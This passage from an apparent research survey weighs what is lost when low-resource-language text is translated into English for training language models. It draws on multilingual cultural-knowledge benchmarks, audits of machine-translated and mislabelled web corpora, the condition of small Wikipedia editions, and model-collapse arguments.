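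The answer might also differ for a language that shares less spelling with English than Basque does. Tamil would be a good choice for a second experiment because it has its own script and more text than most low-resource languages. That experiment would need a quiz like the Basque one, written by Tamil speakers, and a fifth copy of the model trained on both the originals and the translations, since some developers will have both.

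## Asking the same cultural question in the local language and in English

Nobody has yet trained a model on translated Basque newspapers, so the nearest evidence comes from existing models. A researcher can ask a model the same question about Nepali inheritance customs in Nepali and in English, then compare the answers. If only the Nepali answer is right, the model has stored the fact but can't retrieve it when asked in English. That would be evidence against translate-then-answer, in which the model receives only the English translation of the question.

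Directly comparing a model's scores in Nepali and English can be misleading. Most models handle English better than Nepali on any subject, so a wrong answer in Nepali may only mean that the model misinterpreted the question. A model could therefore score higher in English even if it can draw on more knowledge about Nepal when asked in Nepali.

### Separating fluency from knowledge

*The Masked Advantage* tries to separate these two effects by testing 79 models across 13 languages on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The culture-specific questions come from local exams and similar sources, and native speakers confirmed that each needs local knowledge. For eight of the languages, including Telugu and Nepali, they come from INCLUDE, a collection of local exam questions in 44 languages. Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. The culture-agnostic questions, on subjects such as mathematics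 and medicine, come from *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025), a set of English exam questions translated into 41 languages. Every model answered both sets in the local language and in English.

The researchers then calculated three gaps for each model and language. The global gap is the model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English on culture-agnostic questions. It should reflect only how well the model handles the two languages. The local gap is the same difference on culture-specific questions, where general fluency and access to local knowledge both play a part. Subtracting one from the other should leave the access:

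knowledge gap = local gap − global gap

"Ability" here has a technical meaning. The two sets differ in difficulty, and a fall from 90% to 80% is not the same as a fall from 60% to 50%. The first cuts the odds of a right answer from 9 to 1 down to 4 to 1, and the second from 1.5 to 1 down to evens. The researchers therefore used an item response model, a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It gives each question a difficulty b and each model an ability θ, and sets the chance of a right answer at

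P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is one half, and the chance rises as ability exceeds difficulty. A program adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until the predicted chances fit the actual answers as closely as possible. Each question has the same difficulty in both languages, so any difference between the languages appears as a difference in the model's ability. If the gap, local-language ability minus English ability, is 1, the odds of a right answer are about 2.7 times as high in the local language as in English. If it is −1, they are about 2.7 times as high in English.

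The languages fall into four levels by how much digital text they have, with level 1 the lowest.

| Level | Languages | Global gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

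For Telugu and Nepali, the subtraction is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. If a model gets a mathematics question right 80% of the time in English, a gap of −1.22 multiplies the odds by about 0.3, which lowers the figure to 54% in Telugu or Nepali. If the same gap applied to a local history question that the model gets right 60% of the time in English, it would be right only 31% of the time in the local language. With the measured gap of −0.27, the figure is 53%. The model still does slightly better in English, but it does far better in the local language than its general weakness in that language would predict.

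The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations, while the global gap favoured English in all of them. On the culture-specific questions, models clearly did better in the local language for Chinese and French, but English was ahead or about level in most of the other languages, which is what the title means by "masked". The four commercial models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, have the smallest handicap outside English, and they answered most culture-specific questions better in the local language even without correction. Within open model families, the local gap also tended to improve with model size.

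The knowledge gap also varied with a model's country of origin. On Chinese questions, it was 1.44 for Chinese models and 0.74 for other models. The differences were smaller for French models in French and Emirati models in Arabic. Developers in those countries presumably train on more local text, though the training data was not available to the study.

### How far to trust the subtraction

The subtraction assumes that the language handicap is the same for both sets of questions. That is doubtful for two reasons.

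One is subject matter, since science and mathematics make up 45% of the culture-agnostic questions and medicine another 16%. A model has probably read much less in Nepali about virology than about Nepali history, so its handicap may be larger on virology for reasons unrelated to culture. Subtracting the larger handicap would make the knowledge gap look bigger than it is.

The two sets of questions were also translated in opposite directions. The culture-agnostic questions were written in English and translated into the local language, while the culture-specific ones were written in the local language and translated into English. Suppose that a model's handicap in the local language is 0.9 on every question, and that slightly inaccurate wording lowers its performance by another 0.3 on any translated question. The global gap is then −0.9 − 0.3 = −1.2, and the local gap is −0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6.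 The knowledge gap is the difference between them, 0.6, even though culture played no part.

Poor translation could matter most for the lowest-resource languages. Singh and colleagues counted a language as community-translated once volunteers had produced or corrected 50 questions. Telugu met that threshold, while Nepali appears on neither of their lists of human-translated languages. Poor translation can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese and French, which had professional translators, still show knowledge gaps of about 0.9 and 0.8. The direction of the effect is probably right, but its size is less certain, particularly the 0.95 for Telugu and Nepali, which had only 129 and 230 culture-specific questions.

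The study also has a selection effect that works the other way. The researchers kept only English translations that native speakers gave the top rating, meaning that the English was faithful and answerable by itself. This prevented bad translations from spoiling the comparison between languages, but it left only questions that translate well. Raters would tend to mark down a question that depends on a pun or an untranslatable kin term, and the Basque quiz *BERTAQA* likewise excluded questions that depended on knowing Basque. A service that translates users' questions before answering them can't discard the ones that translate badly, so English would do worse in ordinary use than it did here.

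The researchers also excluded models that scored 35% or less on any set, so the results cover only models that can already handle the language. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

### Where the original wins and where English does

Other studies made the comparison without the correction, and their results conflict.

In *CulturALL*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found a clear advantage for asking in the original language. They collected 2,610 practical questions in 14 languages, each set in an everyday situation such as planning a trip or applying for a permit. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.48% correctly in the original language and 36.40% in English translation. The researchers suggest that the translation weakened or lost cultural nuances.

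The drop has at least two other possible causes. One is that the model could search the web, and searches in different languages find different pages. Without web search, it had scored 37.89% on the originals, only about 1.5 percentage points above its English score with search. If searching in English gave no help, most of the drop could come from the search results.

The questions also deliberately omit the country they concern, so the model has to infer it from the wording. In one example from the paper, a model has to identify a late-August festival from a question in Chinese and then suggest suitable flowers. The language itself points to China, and even an accurate translation can remove that clue. *The Masked Advantage* began every culture-specific question with the name of the country, so its English versions kept the clue. A translate-then-answer service could similarly give the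 model the user's location, if it is available.

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage of asking in the local language depends on the topic. Its test questions concern Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, so none of the local languages is low-resource. GPT-4o graded the models' free-text answers against human-written ones. Models generally did better in the local language, most clearly in Chinese and on questions about proverbs, slang and literature. The gap narrowed, and sometimes reversed, for social norms and for everyday knowledge that local people take for granted.

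Web searches on the same questions suggest why. For norms and everyday knowledge, English searches found better pages than searches in the original language. One question is whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film or the trailers start. Hardly anyone in China needs to write that down, but a foreign student might well ask about it online in English. In the Arabic set, local people said they knew the answers to all the questions on social norms, but the best web pages scored only 2.3 out of 10 on them. For language and literature, local people said they knew only 20% of the answers, while the best pages scored 7.2.

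Gaps in a community's own written text complicate the case against English. Some of what the community knows best is missing from that text, so even a perfect translation would not contain it. The only written source may be an outsider's account in English, which includes anything the outsider misunderstood.

The evidence for using English is clearer in several studies. *CulturALL* and *CARE* both cite a 2022 study by Yin and colleagues, which tested the multilingual models of the time on everyday cultural knowledge and found that a country's own language was often not the best one for asking about that country. *The Masked Advantage* cites later work that found translating into English to be a competitive strategy, especially for lower-resource languages.

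In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 100 questions in Nigerian languages about population and health statistics, then translate them into English. The researchers also asked each question about the United Kingdom and the United States. These are the average percentages of correct answers across eight models.

| Country in the question | Asked in English | Asked in Yorùbá |
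|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 49 | 28 |
| United States | 50 | 27 |

Accuracy was higher in English for all three countries, and lowest for Yorùbá questions about Nigeria. But switching from English to Yorùbá reduced the odds of a right answer less for Nigeria (by roughly half) than for the other two countries (by more than 60%). A rough version of the subtraction used in *The Masked Advantage*, applied to these averages, gives a knowledge gap of about 0.3 in favour of Yorùbá. The direction of translation can't have produced this gap, because all the questions were originally in the Nigerian languages, whichever country they concerned. The gap is well below the 0.7 to 0.95 in *The Masked Advantage*, and it could be due to chance, since there were 100 questions and the Nigerian answers to 81 of them came from a single survey report.

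A Yorùbá speaker would get a wrong answer from the model nearly nine times in ten. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the models lacked most of the Nigerian facts in every language. To check whether the models had the answers but could not produce them in a Nigerian language, they asked questions in that language and requested answers in English. Average scores changed by less than two points in every language.

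They contrast this with Afri-MCQA, a set of questions on everyday culture in 15 African languages, where language was the main obstacle. They attribute the difference to the web, which covers everyday culture well but not official statistics. When they tested their best model in English on facts about all 54 African countries, it scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics, but 26% on statistics. Culture questions were a small part of that test, and the 96% score suggests they covered well-known facts.

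### Why the results differ, and when to translate a question

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Asking in the local language works best when the model is strong in that language, local people write about the topic, and the English version loses a clue that the original contained. Asking in English works best with weaker models, with very small languages, and on customs that foreigners describe more often than locals do. If the model never learned the fact, the choice of language hardly matters.

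Translation quality also affects the results, as the Basque quiz showed, so English will look better in a study that translates its questions carefully than in one that runs them all through a poor machine translation system.

Translate-then-answer, which papers often call "translate-test", lets the model work in its best language but loses some access to local knowledge and introduces some translation errors. It is probably still worth doing for a question in Nepali with a small open model, since results were slightly better in English even for the carefully translated questions in *The Masked Advantage*. With a current commercial model, the service should usually pass the question on as the user wrote it. Developers should retest the method each time they change models.

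Multiple-choice tests also leave out translating the answer back into the user's language, which a real service has to do, because the model only has to pick an option. If a user asks in Northern Sámi which relative traditionally does something, and the English answer is "the uncle", the service has no basis for choosing among the three Northern Sámi words for "uncle".

### Benchmarks translated from English

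Most scores developers publish for smaller languages come from translated benchmarks, which can completely hide a loss of local knowledge. The best known is MMLU, an English exam with 57 subjects. Many groups have machine-translated it, and Singh and colleagues produced a more careful version, partly with professional and volunteer translators. They also had 200 annotators review 2,850 of the original questions and mark those that required knowledge of a culture, region or dialect.

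The annotators marked 28% of the questions. Of the questions they linked to a particular culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, and about three-quarters of those needed knowledge of the United States. South Asia accounted for 4%. One question is about voting behaviour in the United States and another about stages of white racial identity. A model can score well on the Telugu version of this exam without knowing anything about how Telugu speakers live. If a developer replaced all the Telugu text in a training set with English translations in which every kin term had become "uncle" or "aunt", the exam would not detect the change, as long as the model could still read Telugu.

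Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models separately on the culturally sensitive and culture-agnostic questions, and compared each ranking with the overall ranking on all 2,850 questions. On average per language, the models moved a combined 3.7 places on the culture-agnostic questions and 7.3 on the culturally sensitive ones. The larger shift is about half a place per model, so the reordering is mild. Part of the difference between the two figures arises because culture-agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking is bound to resemble the overall one. The finding supports reporting the two scores separately, as the researchers recommend, but it is weak evidence about minority cultures because the exam's culturally sensitive questions are mostly American.

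*LAG-MMLU* (Etori, Kanepajs et al., 2025) tested six models on 112 MMLU questions in Latvian and Giriama, a Bantu language with about 700,000 speakers in Kenya.

| Version of the questions | Average of six models | Best model (o1-preview) |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 83.6% | 87.5% |
| Latvian, machine translation edited by a person | 74.3% | 84.8% |
| Latvian, machine translation only | 71.3% | 82.1% |
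| Giriama, human translation | 47.6% | 64.3% |

One of the questions is what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492, according to the nursery rhyme. The answer is "blue", which rhymes with "two" in English. In Giriama the answer is *buluu*, which loses the rhyme, and a child in Kilifi County has no reason to know the original. Even in Giriama, the question tests recall of an American rhyme, and knowledge of Giriama lullabies would not help a model answer it.

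The low Giriama scores still matter because they show that these 2024 models understood the language poorly, though some of the drop may come from the translation, which relied on a single translator. The researchers could not try machine translation because the software kept misidentifying Giriama as Swahili. If a later model closed the gap with English, that would show better comprehension of Giriama, but not more knowledge of the people who speak it. For Latvian, editing the machine translation made no statistically significant difference, which is reassuring about the wording of translated tests, but better wording doesn't change what the questions are about.

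Questions written from the start in the local language avoid this problem. INCLUDE contains such questions, as does *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,064 factual questions that native speakers drew from local sources in 11 languages. Models ranked very differently on MSQA than on SimpleQA, a factual test written in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 68% correct, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 55%. This ranking is somewhat uncertain because Gemini 3.1 Pro also marked the answers. The researchers had also used earlier GPT, DeepSeek and Doubao models to find questions that were too easy, which may have put those model families at a disadvantage.

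A test written by native speakers may not cover what a community would most mind losing. INCLUDE consists of exam questions, so it favours what ministries and professional bodies examine, such as national history and licensing rules. *MSQA* covers 11 languages, all of them large. Neither would be much use for checking whether a model had retained knowledge such as Bodo recipes.

### What these tests cannot show about training data

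All of these studies test finished models, and nobody can tell from an answer which text it came from. A model that answers a question about Nepali weddings may have learned the answer from a Nepali newspaper, an English translation of that newspaper or an anthropologist's book. The positive knowledge gaps in *The Masked Advantage* could mean that the facts appeared only in local-language text, or that they appeared in both languages and the model retrieves them more easily when asked in the local language. If the facts appeared only in local-language text, translating that text for training would put them into English for the first time. If they were already in English, the translation would add little.

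For the same reason, a smaller knowledge gap would not show that less had been lost. Training on English translations of Telugu pages might shrink the gap by making the facts easier to reach in English. Replacing the Telugu pages with the translations might also shrink it, by making the facts harder to reach in Telugu. Telling these apart would require separate scores in each language, before and after the change.

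A model's test score can also rise without much new knowledge. *CARE* was mainly meant to train models on native speakers' preferences. Speakers ranked nine models' answers to questions about their own cultures, and Guo and colleagues used the best and worst answers to tune smaller models. Tuning on about 1,500 questions from the Chinese part raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on Chinese culture from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 10, but barely moved Mistral 7B's from 3.5. They conclude that a model needs some knowledge of a culture before such tuning can help. Llama's gain fits that only loosely, since it started almost as low as Mistral. But so few questions can't have taught Llama much about China, so a good part of its gain probably came from using knowledge it already had.

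Comparing answers in two languages reveals least about the most serious losses. If a fact was never in the training data, or its source was included only in a translation that omitted the fact, the model will be wrong in both languages and the comparison will show no gap. This was roughly the case for most of the Nigerian statistics in *NaijaFacts*, though nobody suggests that translation had removed them. To find out whether translation removed a fact, a researcher has to know what the original text said and whether that text was in the training data.

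## Audits of web corpora and small Wikipedias

In small languages, many of the originals that a researcher could check a translation against were translated from English. Suppose a website machine-translates an English article of tips for boat owners into Maltese. A developer who later translates the page back into English for training gets the same tips with a few extra errors and counts them as Maltese content, though the page never contained anything about Maltese culture. The share of such pages on the web affects both what translation into English can preserve and what a model can learn from the untranslated text.

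### Sentences that appear in many languages at once

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for machine translation by counting how many languages each sentence appears in. They took pairs of sentences from Common Crawl that a neural network had matched by meaning, and grouped together pairs that shared a sentence. If the English "hello" pairs with the Spanish "hola" and the Portuguese "olá", the three form one group. The number of languages in a group is its parallelism.

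The resulting corpus contained 6.38 billion sentences in 90 languages, and 57.1% of them belonged to sets of translations in three or more languages. The average number of languages per set was 4.0 for sentences in the ten languages with the most text and 8.6 for those in the ten with the least. A sentence in one of the smallest languages that had any translation therefore had seven or eight on average.

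Adding another language costs almost nothing with machine translation, unlike with human translators, so a sentence that exists in ten languages is more likely to be machine-translated than one that exists in two. If so, translation quality should fall as the number of languages rises. Thompson and colleagues tested this with CometQE, a version of COMET that needs no human translation for comparison.

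| Languages in the group | Share of all sentences | Average length in English (characters) | Quality score | Conversation and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 104 | 74.5 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 86 | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 71 | 70.4 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 60 | 68.3 | 40.1% |

For the last column, linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic. Thompson and colleagues then took 100 of the "conversation and opinion" sentences that appeared in many languages and searched for them on the web. Most came from articles that took little effort or knowledge to write, on subjects such as how to be taken more seriously at work. The English showed no signs of translation, so they concluded that the articles were written in English and then translated in bulk, probably to sell advertising. Food and drink, by contrast, fell from 1.7% of the sentences in two languages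 to 0.9% of those in eight or more. For cultural content, the choice of articles may matter more than translation errors, because an English advice column contains nothing about Zulu life even if its translation into Zulu is flawless.

All this is an inference, because nobody observed how the pages were made. Human translators produced much of the other text that exists in many languages, including software menus, United Nations documents and the Bible. The quality scores cover only translations among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, so the decline in the table was not measured in any low-resource language. The network that matched the sentences is also biased toward machine translations over human ones, which would inflate the count. Direct but informal support for the inference comes from the developers of ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages, who told Thompson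 and colleagues that simple rules for removing the output of website translation plug-ins eliminated most of their sentence pairs in low-resource languages.

The 57.1% is a share of the sentences that had at least one translation, though people often misread it as a share of the web. In the crawls, 9.4% of distinct English sentences and 17.5% of distinct French sentences had a translation. That share could be much higher for smaller languages, and Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all the web text in those languages. But they could calculate the share for only 54 of their 90 languages, so their conclusion is plausible but unmeasured for the other 36, which have the least text.

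The crawls also date from December 2017 to February 2020, before anyone could ask a chatbot for an article in Yorùbá. The share of machine-made text has presumably risen since then in languages that translation systems support. Thousands of other languages had no such system in those years, so the crawls could hardly have included machine-translated text in them.

### Corpora in the wrong language

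Some of the text in a small language's corpus is not in that language. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) had 51 volunteers read samples from 205 single-language or paired corpora in five public datasets, usually 100 lines from each. The volunteers marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all, and in the paired corpora they also marked wrong translations. One sentence labelled as Zaza, a language of eastern Turkey, was in Irish.

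| Dataset | Corpora checked | Correct lines, all languages counted equally | Correct lines, weighted by corpus size | Corpora less than half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned (paired) | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl 7.1 (paired) | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix (paired) | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

The gap between the two middle columns shows why developers could overlook the problem. In mC4, which Google used to train a multilingual model, 93% of the text was fine because most of it was in large languages, but the quality was much lower for a typical language in the sample. In 15 of the 205 corpora, the volunteers found no correct sentences.

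Kreutzer and colleagues chose the smallest corpora, so these averages do not describe whole datasets. Many of the volunteers did not speak the language they were checking and relied on dictionaries and web searches. They were also told to be lenient, so the figures for correct lines are closer to an upper limit. More importantly, the scheme had no label for machine translation. A fluent Zulu sentence in a Zulu corpus counts as correct whether a person or a translation plug-in produced it. The machine translation that Thompson and colleagues found is therefore additional to these errors.

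Developers have since begun to audit their own collections. For *MADLAD-400* (2023), Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues at Google inspected 20 documents in each of 498 languages and dropped 79, mostly because the text was noise or there was almost none of it. They did this partly to avoid "representation washing", in which a dataset's long list of languages gives a false impression of what it covers. Two people did nearly all the reading and did not speak most of the languages, so they could spot gibberish but could not tell whether text in a language such as Bodo was well written.

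*FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on the collection behind FineTranslations, explains why so much mislabelled text gets through. If a language classifier wrongly labels one in a thousand Spanish pages as Asturian, a billion Spanish pages will produce a million false Asturian ones, which could easily outnumber the real ones. In some low-resource corpora, pages from a larger relative made up more than 90% of the data. To remedy this, Hugging Face listed words for each language that are common in it and rare elsewhere, and removed documents that contained none of them. In roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, this applied to more than a tenth of the documents. In a check of three languages, the share of correctly labelled text rose by almost 30% in some cases.

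Word lists like these can wrongly exclude pages in mixed or closely related varieties. An English-based pidgin, for example, shares so much vocabulary with English that genuine pages may fail the test. The pipeline therefore kept failed pages if their web address pointed to the right language. This is a sensible fix, but it does not help when a pidgin speaker posts on a general website.

### Scripture, and what the filters remove

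The text that remains after cleaning is often religious. Kudugunta and colleagues noted significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of their 498 languages and of Jehovah's Witnesses material in 37. *FineWeb2* counts a language once for each script it uses, which gives 1,868 sets. In 1,320 of these, Bible and Wikipedia sites supply more than half the documents. The other 548 correspond roughly to the 500-odd languages that FineTranslations kept. Only 203 of the 1,868 sets contain 10,000 documents or more.

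Part of the explanation is that missionaries have translated the Bible into languages in which few other people have published anything online. Language classifiers also contribute, because they need sample text to learn from, and for many languages the only clean sample was the Bible. *FineWeb2* names this as one cause of the narrow range of sources. A classifier trained on the Bible will probably recognise a sermon more easily than an argument about football, especially one with casual spelling and words borrowed from Spanish. The religious share of a corpus may therefore be larger than the religious share of what speakers have put online. Nobody can correct for this without finding the pages the classifier missed.

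Filters then remove more text. Text in small languages skips the quality classifiers but still goes through simpler rules, which make it fairly clear what kinds of writing are at risk. Kudugunta and colleagues first discarded every page without at least three lines of 200 characters (about 35 English words), a rule that mC4 also used. Song lyrics, most poems, a list of proverbs and a recipe in short steps would all fail. A later rule counted a sentence as questionable if more than half its words began with capital letters. This would flag a genealogy or a list of mourners at a funeral as well as a navigation menu. They discarded any document in which more than a fifth of the sentences were questionable.

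These rules are used because they remove junk, and most of what they remove probably is junk. Losing an occasional poem hardly matters in a language with a billion pages, but it matters much more in the cleaned version of MADLAD-400, where the median language has 1,700 documents left.

Filtering with lists of offensive words causes a different problem, because it can remove harmless text. Kudugunta and colleagues tried a filter on translated sentence pairs that rejected a pair if a listed word appeared on only one side. In 40 languages, among them Acehnese, Dinka and Hausa, it flagged more than 3% of the documents. Much of the flagged text in Chinese and Korean was pornography, but in most of the other languages the filter was catching harmless words spelled like offensive ones. In Indonesian, Urdu, Persian and a few more, it was removing text from the Qur'an, because the lists included words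 such as *kafir* (unbeliever), "mercy" and "purity". Kudugunta and colleagues judged the filter unusable in most cases. A developer who applied the same lists to an Indonesian corpus without checking what they removed would have noticed only that the file was slightly smaller.

*FineWeb2* took more care to fit its rules to each language, and for one group of filters it used Wikipedia as the standard. The pipeline measured features such as line length on a language's Wikipedia, set each limit to exclude the most extreme 10% of that text, and applied the same limits to web pages. This is much better than applying English limits to Tamil, and models trained on the filtered text scored higher in all nine languages used for the design. But it favours pages that resemble encyclopedia articles, and the tests did not measure cultural knowledge or diversity, as the paper acknowledges. Hugging Face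 also released the text from before these filters, so a Faroese speaker could check whether the rejected pages were spam or culturally valuable texts such as ballads.

### The condition of small Wikipedias

If Wikipedia is to be the standard, its small editions need to be good, but their quality varies widely. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) cleaned every non-English edition using steps that developers normally apply to raw web text, removing characters from the wrong script and duplicate or near-duplicate articles. This eliminated 29% of the articles and 12% of the text.

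The cleaning removed almost 60% of the Yorùbá articles, many of which contained only the word *Ìtokasí*, "Reference". In Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 48 articles on different places consisted of the same sentence. The Cebuano edition, from the Philippines, had 6.1 million articles, more than almost any other. Bots had generated an estimated 99% of them, and the cleaning removed 80%. The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming was mostly a copy of the English one, which can happen when someone starts an article in a translation tool and never finishes.

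A small Wikipedia edition can still be good. Tatariya and colleagues sorted editions into four quality groups. The best group included 113 of the languages with the least digital text, while Swedish, with 2.6 million articles, was in the third. The researchers suggest that these small editions have dedicated moderators. However, their method detects repetition, and a machine translation of an English article doesn't repeat other text in its edition, so an edition full of such translations could end up in the best group. They acknowledge that translated text in Wikipedia is hard to detect without human readers.

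They also tested whether the discarded articles were useful by training small models with and without them. For most of the 50 languages, scores on a test of sorting texts by topic differed by less than five points. In Cebuano, cleaning raised the score by 12%. In Acehnese, which had only 13,000 articles before cleaning, it lowered the score by 12 points, so even repetitive text apparently helped. When they instead adapted a larger multilingual model to Acehnese, cleaning raised the score by 8 points. Developers who train a model with no other source of text therefore need whatever there is, while those adapting a model already trained on related languages can be more selective. Sorting texts by topic is a poor test of whether the articles contained accurate information about Aceh.

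Human readers gave the strongest account of machine translation in these editions. In September 2025, Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* on several small Wikipedias, including those in Greenlandic and in Inuktitut, a related language of northern Canada. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that uncorrected machine translations made up between 40% and 60% of their articles. The volunteers know their editions well, but they were estimating rather than counting from a sample, and those who regularly delete bad articles may well overestimate their share because they remember them best.

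Almost nobody who wrote articles for the Greenlandic Wikipedia spoke the language. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which summarises the magazine's findings, describes invented words, faulty grammar and absurd factual errors. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the edition, found that many pages were not real Greenlandic, though they could look like it to people who could not read the language.

Wikipedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic edition on 12 September 2025. According to *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a copy of the decision, only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, although the language has about 60,000 speakers. The only active administrator had been deleting machine-made nonsense. The committee judged that the edition risked harming the language and sent any content worth keeping to the Incubator, where Wikimedia hosts trial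 editions. Closure stops the edition from growing but does not withdraw the copies developers already have. FineWeb2's crawls end in April 2024, more than a year before the decision.

Machine translation into Greenlandic can be better than it was on Wikipedia. Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) describes a working system that the company Media Catch built for the newspaper Sermitsiaq. The newspaper has published every article in both Greenlandic and Danish since 1958, which gives it the kind of parallel corpus most small languages lack. It also kept all its human translators, so someone can correct the output before readers see it, whereas the Wikipedia articles had no such check.

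By contrast, the Nawat edition, in an Indigenous language of El Salvador, won official recognition in January 2026 after 16 years in the Incubator, according to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026). It had been dormant for much of that time, until a local group revived it by recruiting and training contributors. Recognition does not guarantee good articles, but the committee requires signs that a language community wants the edition and can sustain it, which Greenlandic never had.

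Larger Wikipedia editions have started to act against careless translation too. In March 2026, *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quoted a 404 Media report that editors had restricted several contributors whom an outside party was paying to translate articles with AI, after finding invented material in the translations. Such restrictions depend on having editors who can notice these errors.

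Wikipedia editions in other languages appear to contain much that is not copied from the English edition. *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias* (Taylor, 2026) found that the other 35 editions cite 2.3 million research publications that the English one does not, out of 5.4 million in all. Larger editions generally had a higher share of publications that no other edition cited. Citations are only a rough sign of distinct content, but the finding counts against Hugging Face's rule for choosing languages, which in effect treated Wikipedia text as automatically worthless for translation into English. The rule makes sense for neglected editions, but it may exclude the best local writing available in languages whose editions are well kept.

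### A loop between translators and the web

Bad articles can affect people who never read them, because the articles can become training data. Someone pastes an English article into a translation tool and publishes the faulty Greenlandic. A crawler collects the page, and a classifier labels it as Greenlandic, which is correct or close enough. A developer trains a new translation system or language model on it, the new system learns some of the faults, and people use it to publish more articles. Eurac Research calls this a "doom loop". It also affects translation into English, because a system that has learned false meanings for Greenlandic words will mistranslate genuine Greenlandic pages, and its English will be fluent whether or not the translation is right.

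Separate pieces of evidence show that machine translations fill some Wikipedia editions, that developers train on Wikipedia, and that many languages have little else to train on, but nobody has traced a particular error through the whole loop. Retraining on machine output can also be useful when a developer controls it. Kudugunta and colleagues translated up to two million samples per language with one of their own models and used the results to train another. They discarded a translation if it had copied the source or if translating it back produced text that differed too much from the original, and they mixed the rest with an equal amount of ordinary data. A Wikipedia article in bad Greenlandic has not passed these checks, and the developer does not know that a machine wrote it.

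Research on "model collapse" suggests what could happen if the loop ran unchecked. In *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text that the previous one had generated. Quality fell from one generation to the next, and rare content disappeared first. The University of Potsdam's *Happy Birthday, Wikipedia. Seriously* (2026) recounts that Emily Wenger's commentary in the same journal compared the process to the game in which each player whispers a sentence to the next.

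A small calculation shows why rare content is the most exposed. Suppose that a corpus contains the name of a certain rite three times. A model learns from the corpus and writes a new one of the same length, using every word as often as before on average. Chance may give the new corpus five uses of the name, or one, or none. The probability of none is about

e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

If the next model trains only on the new corpus, a name that has dropped out cannot return. By the same calculation, the name has about a 39% chance of being lost after five rounds and 60% after ten. For a word that starts with 100 uses, the chance is still practically zero. A model could therefore keep its grammar and common vocabulary for a long time while losing the names of rites, dishes and villages.

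The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that developers usually keep their old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that errors stayed within limits when each generation trained on the original text and all the text generated so far. In the example, the three original uses of the name stay in the corpus.

This is a strong reply to the loss that comes from chance. It is weaker against a system that consistently prefers common words, like the one that used *présidente* less than half as often as the original French. Suppose that each new system uses a rare word half as often as its training text does. If each generation trains only on the last one's output, the word's frequency after ten rounds is (1/2)¹⁰ of what it was, or about 0.1%. If the developer instead keeps everything and adds one equal batch of generated text per round, the word's frequency in the whole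 collection changes at the step from i − 1 batches to i by the factor

1 − 1/(2i).

Multiplying these factors from i = 2 to i = 11 gives 0.34, so the word is now about a third as common as it was. That is far better than a thousandth, but its frequency is still falling, and the native text is now one batch in eleven.

The proportions in small languages can be much more lopsided than that. Idahl and colleagues' collection of text translated from English has 79 times as many Nynorsk tokens as the web text in HPLT 3.0, and the ratios for Irish and Maltese are even higher. That collection is labelled as translated, so a developer can limit how much of it to use. Machine-translated text on the open web is still rarely labelled, so a developer who wants to keep the native text has to find it first.

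There are also good reasons to doubt that small languages will collapse. In the experiments, each model learned only from earlier models, whereas a translation system gets new English sentences every time, so the articles' content need not decay even if the Greenlandic wording does. People also continue to write in their own languages. And translation technology has improved dramatically over the last decade, as Thompson and colleagues point out, while machine translations were accumulating on the web. If the loop has been doing harm, better methods have outweighed it in most of the languages measured. Greenlandic and Inuktitut may be exceptions because they have so little other text to offset the bad pages.

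A direct test of how machine-made pages affect translation would need little computing. A researcher could train one Greenlandic translation system on a full web crawl and another on the same crawl without the machine-made pages, then have speakers compare the English and Greenlandic that each produces. Sorting the pages would be difficult because it requires readers fluent enough to recognise false Greenlandic, and Wikipedia had found only one person willing to do that.

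## What speakers say, and who controls the data

A fluent reader can judge whether a machine translated a page correctly, and may also have a view on whether anyone should have translated it. Since 2022, researchers have asked speakers of small languages about machine translation in several interviews and surveys. Most of the questions were about translation as a service, such as help reading a hospital form or a Wikipedia article, which differs from using people's translated writing as training data.

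### Interviews and surveys

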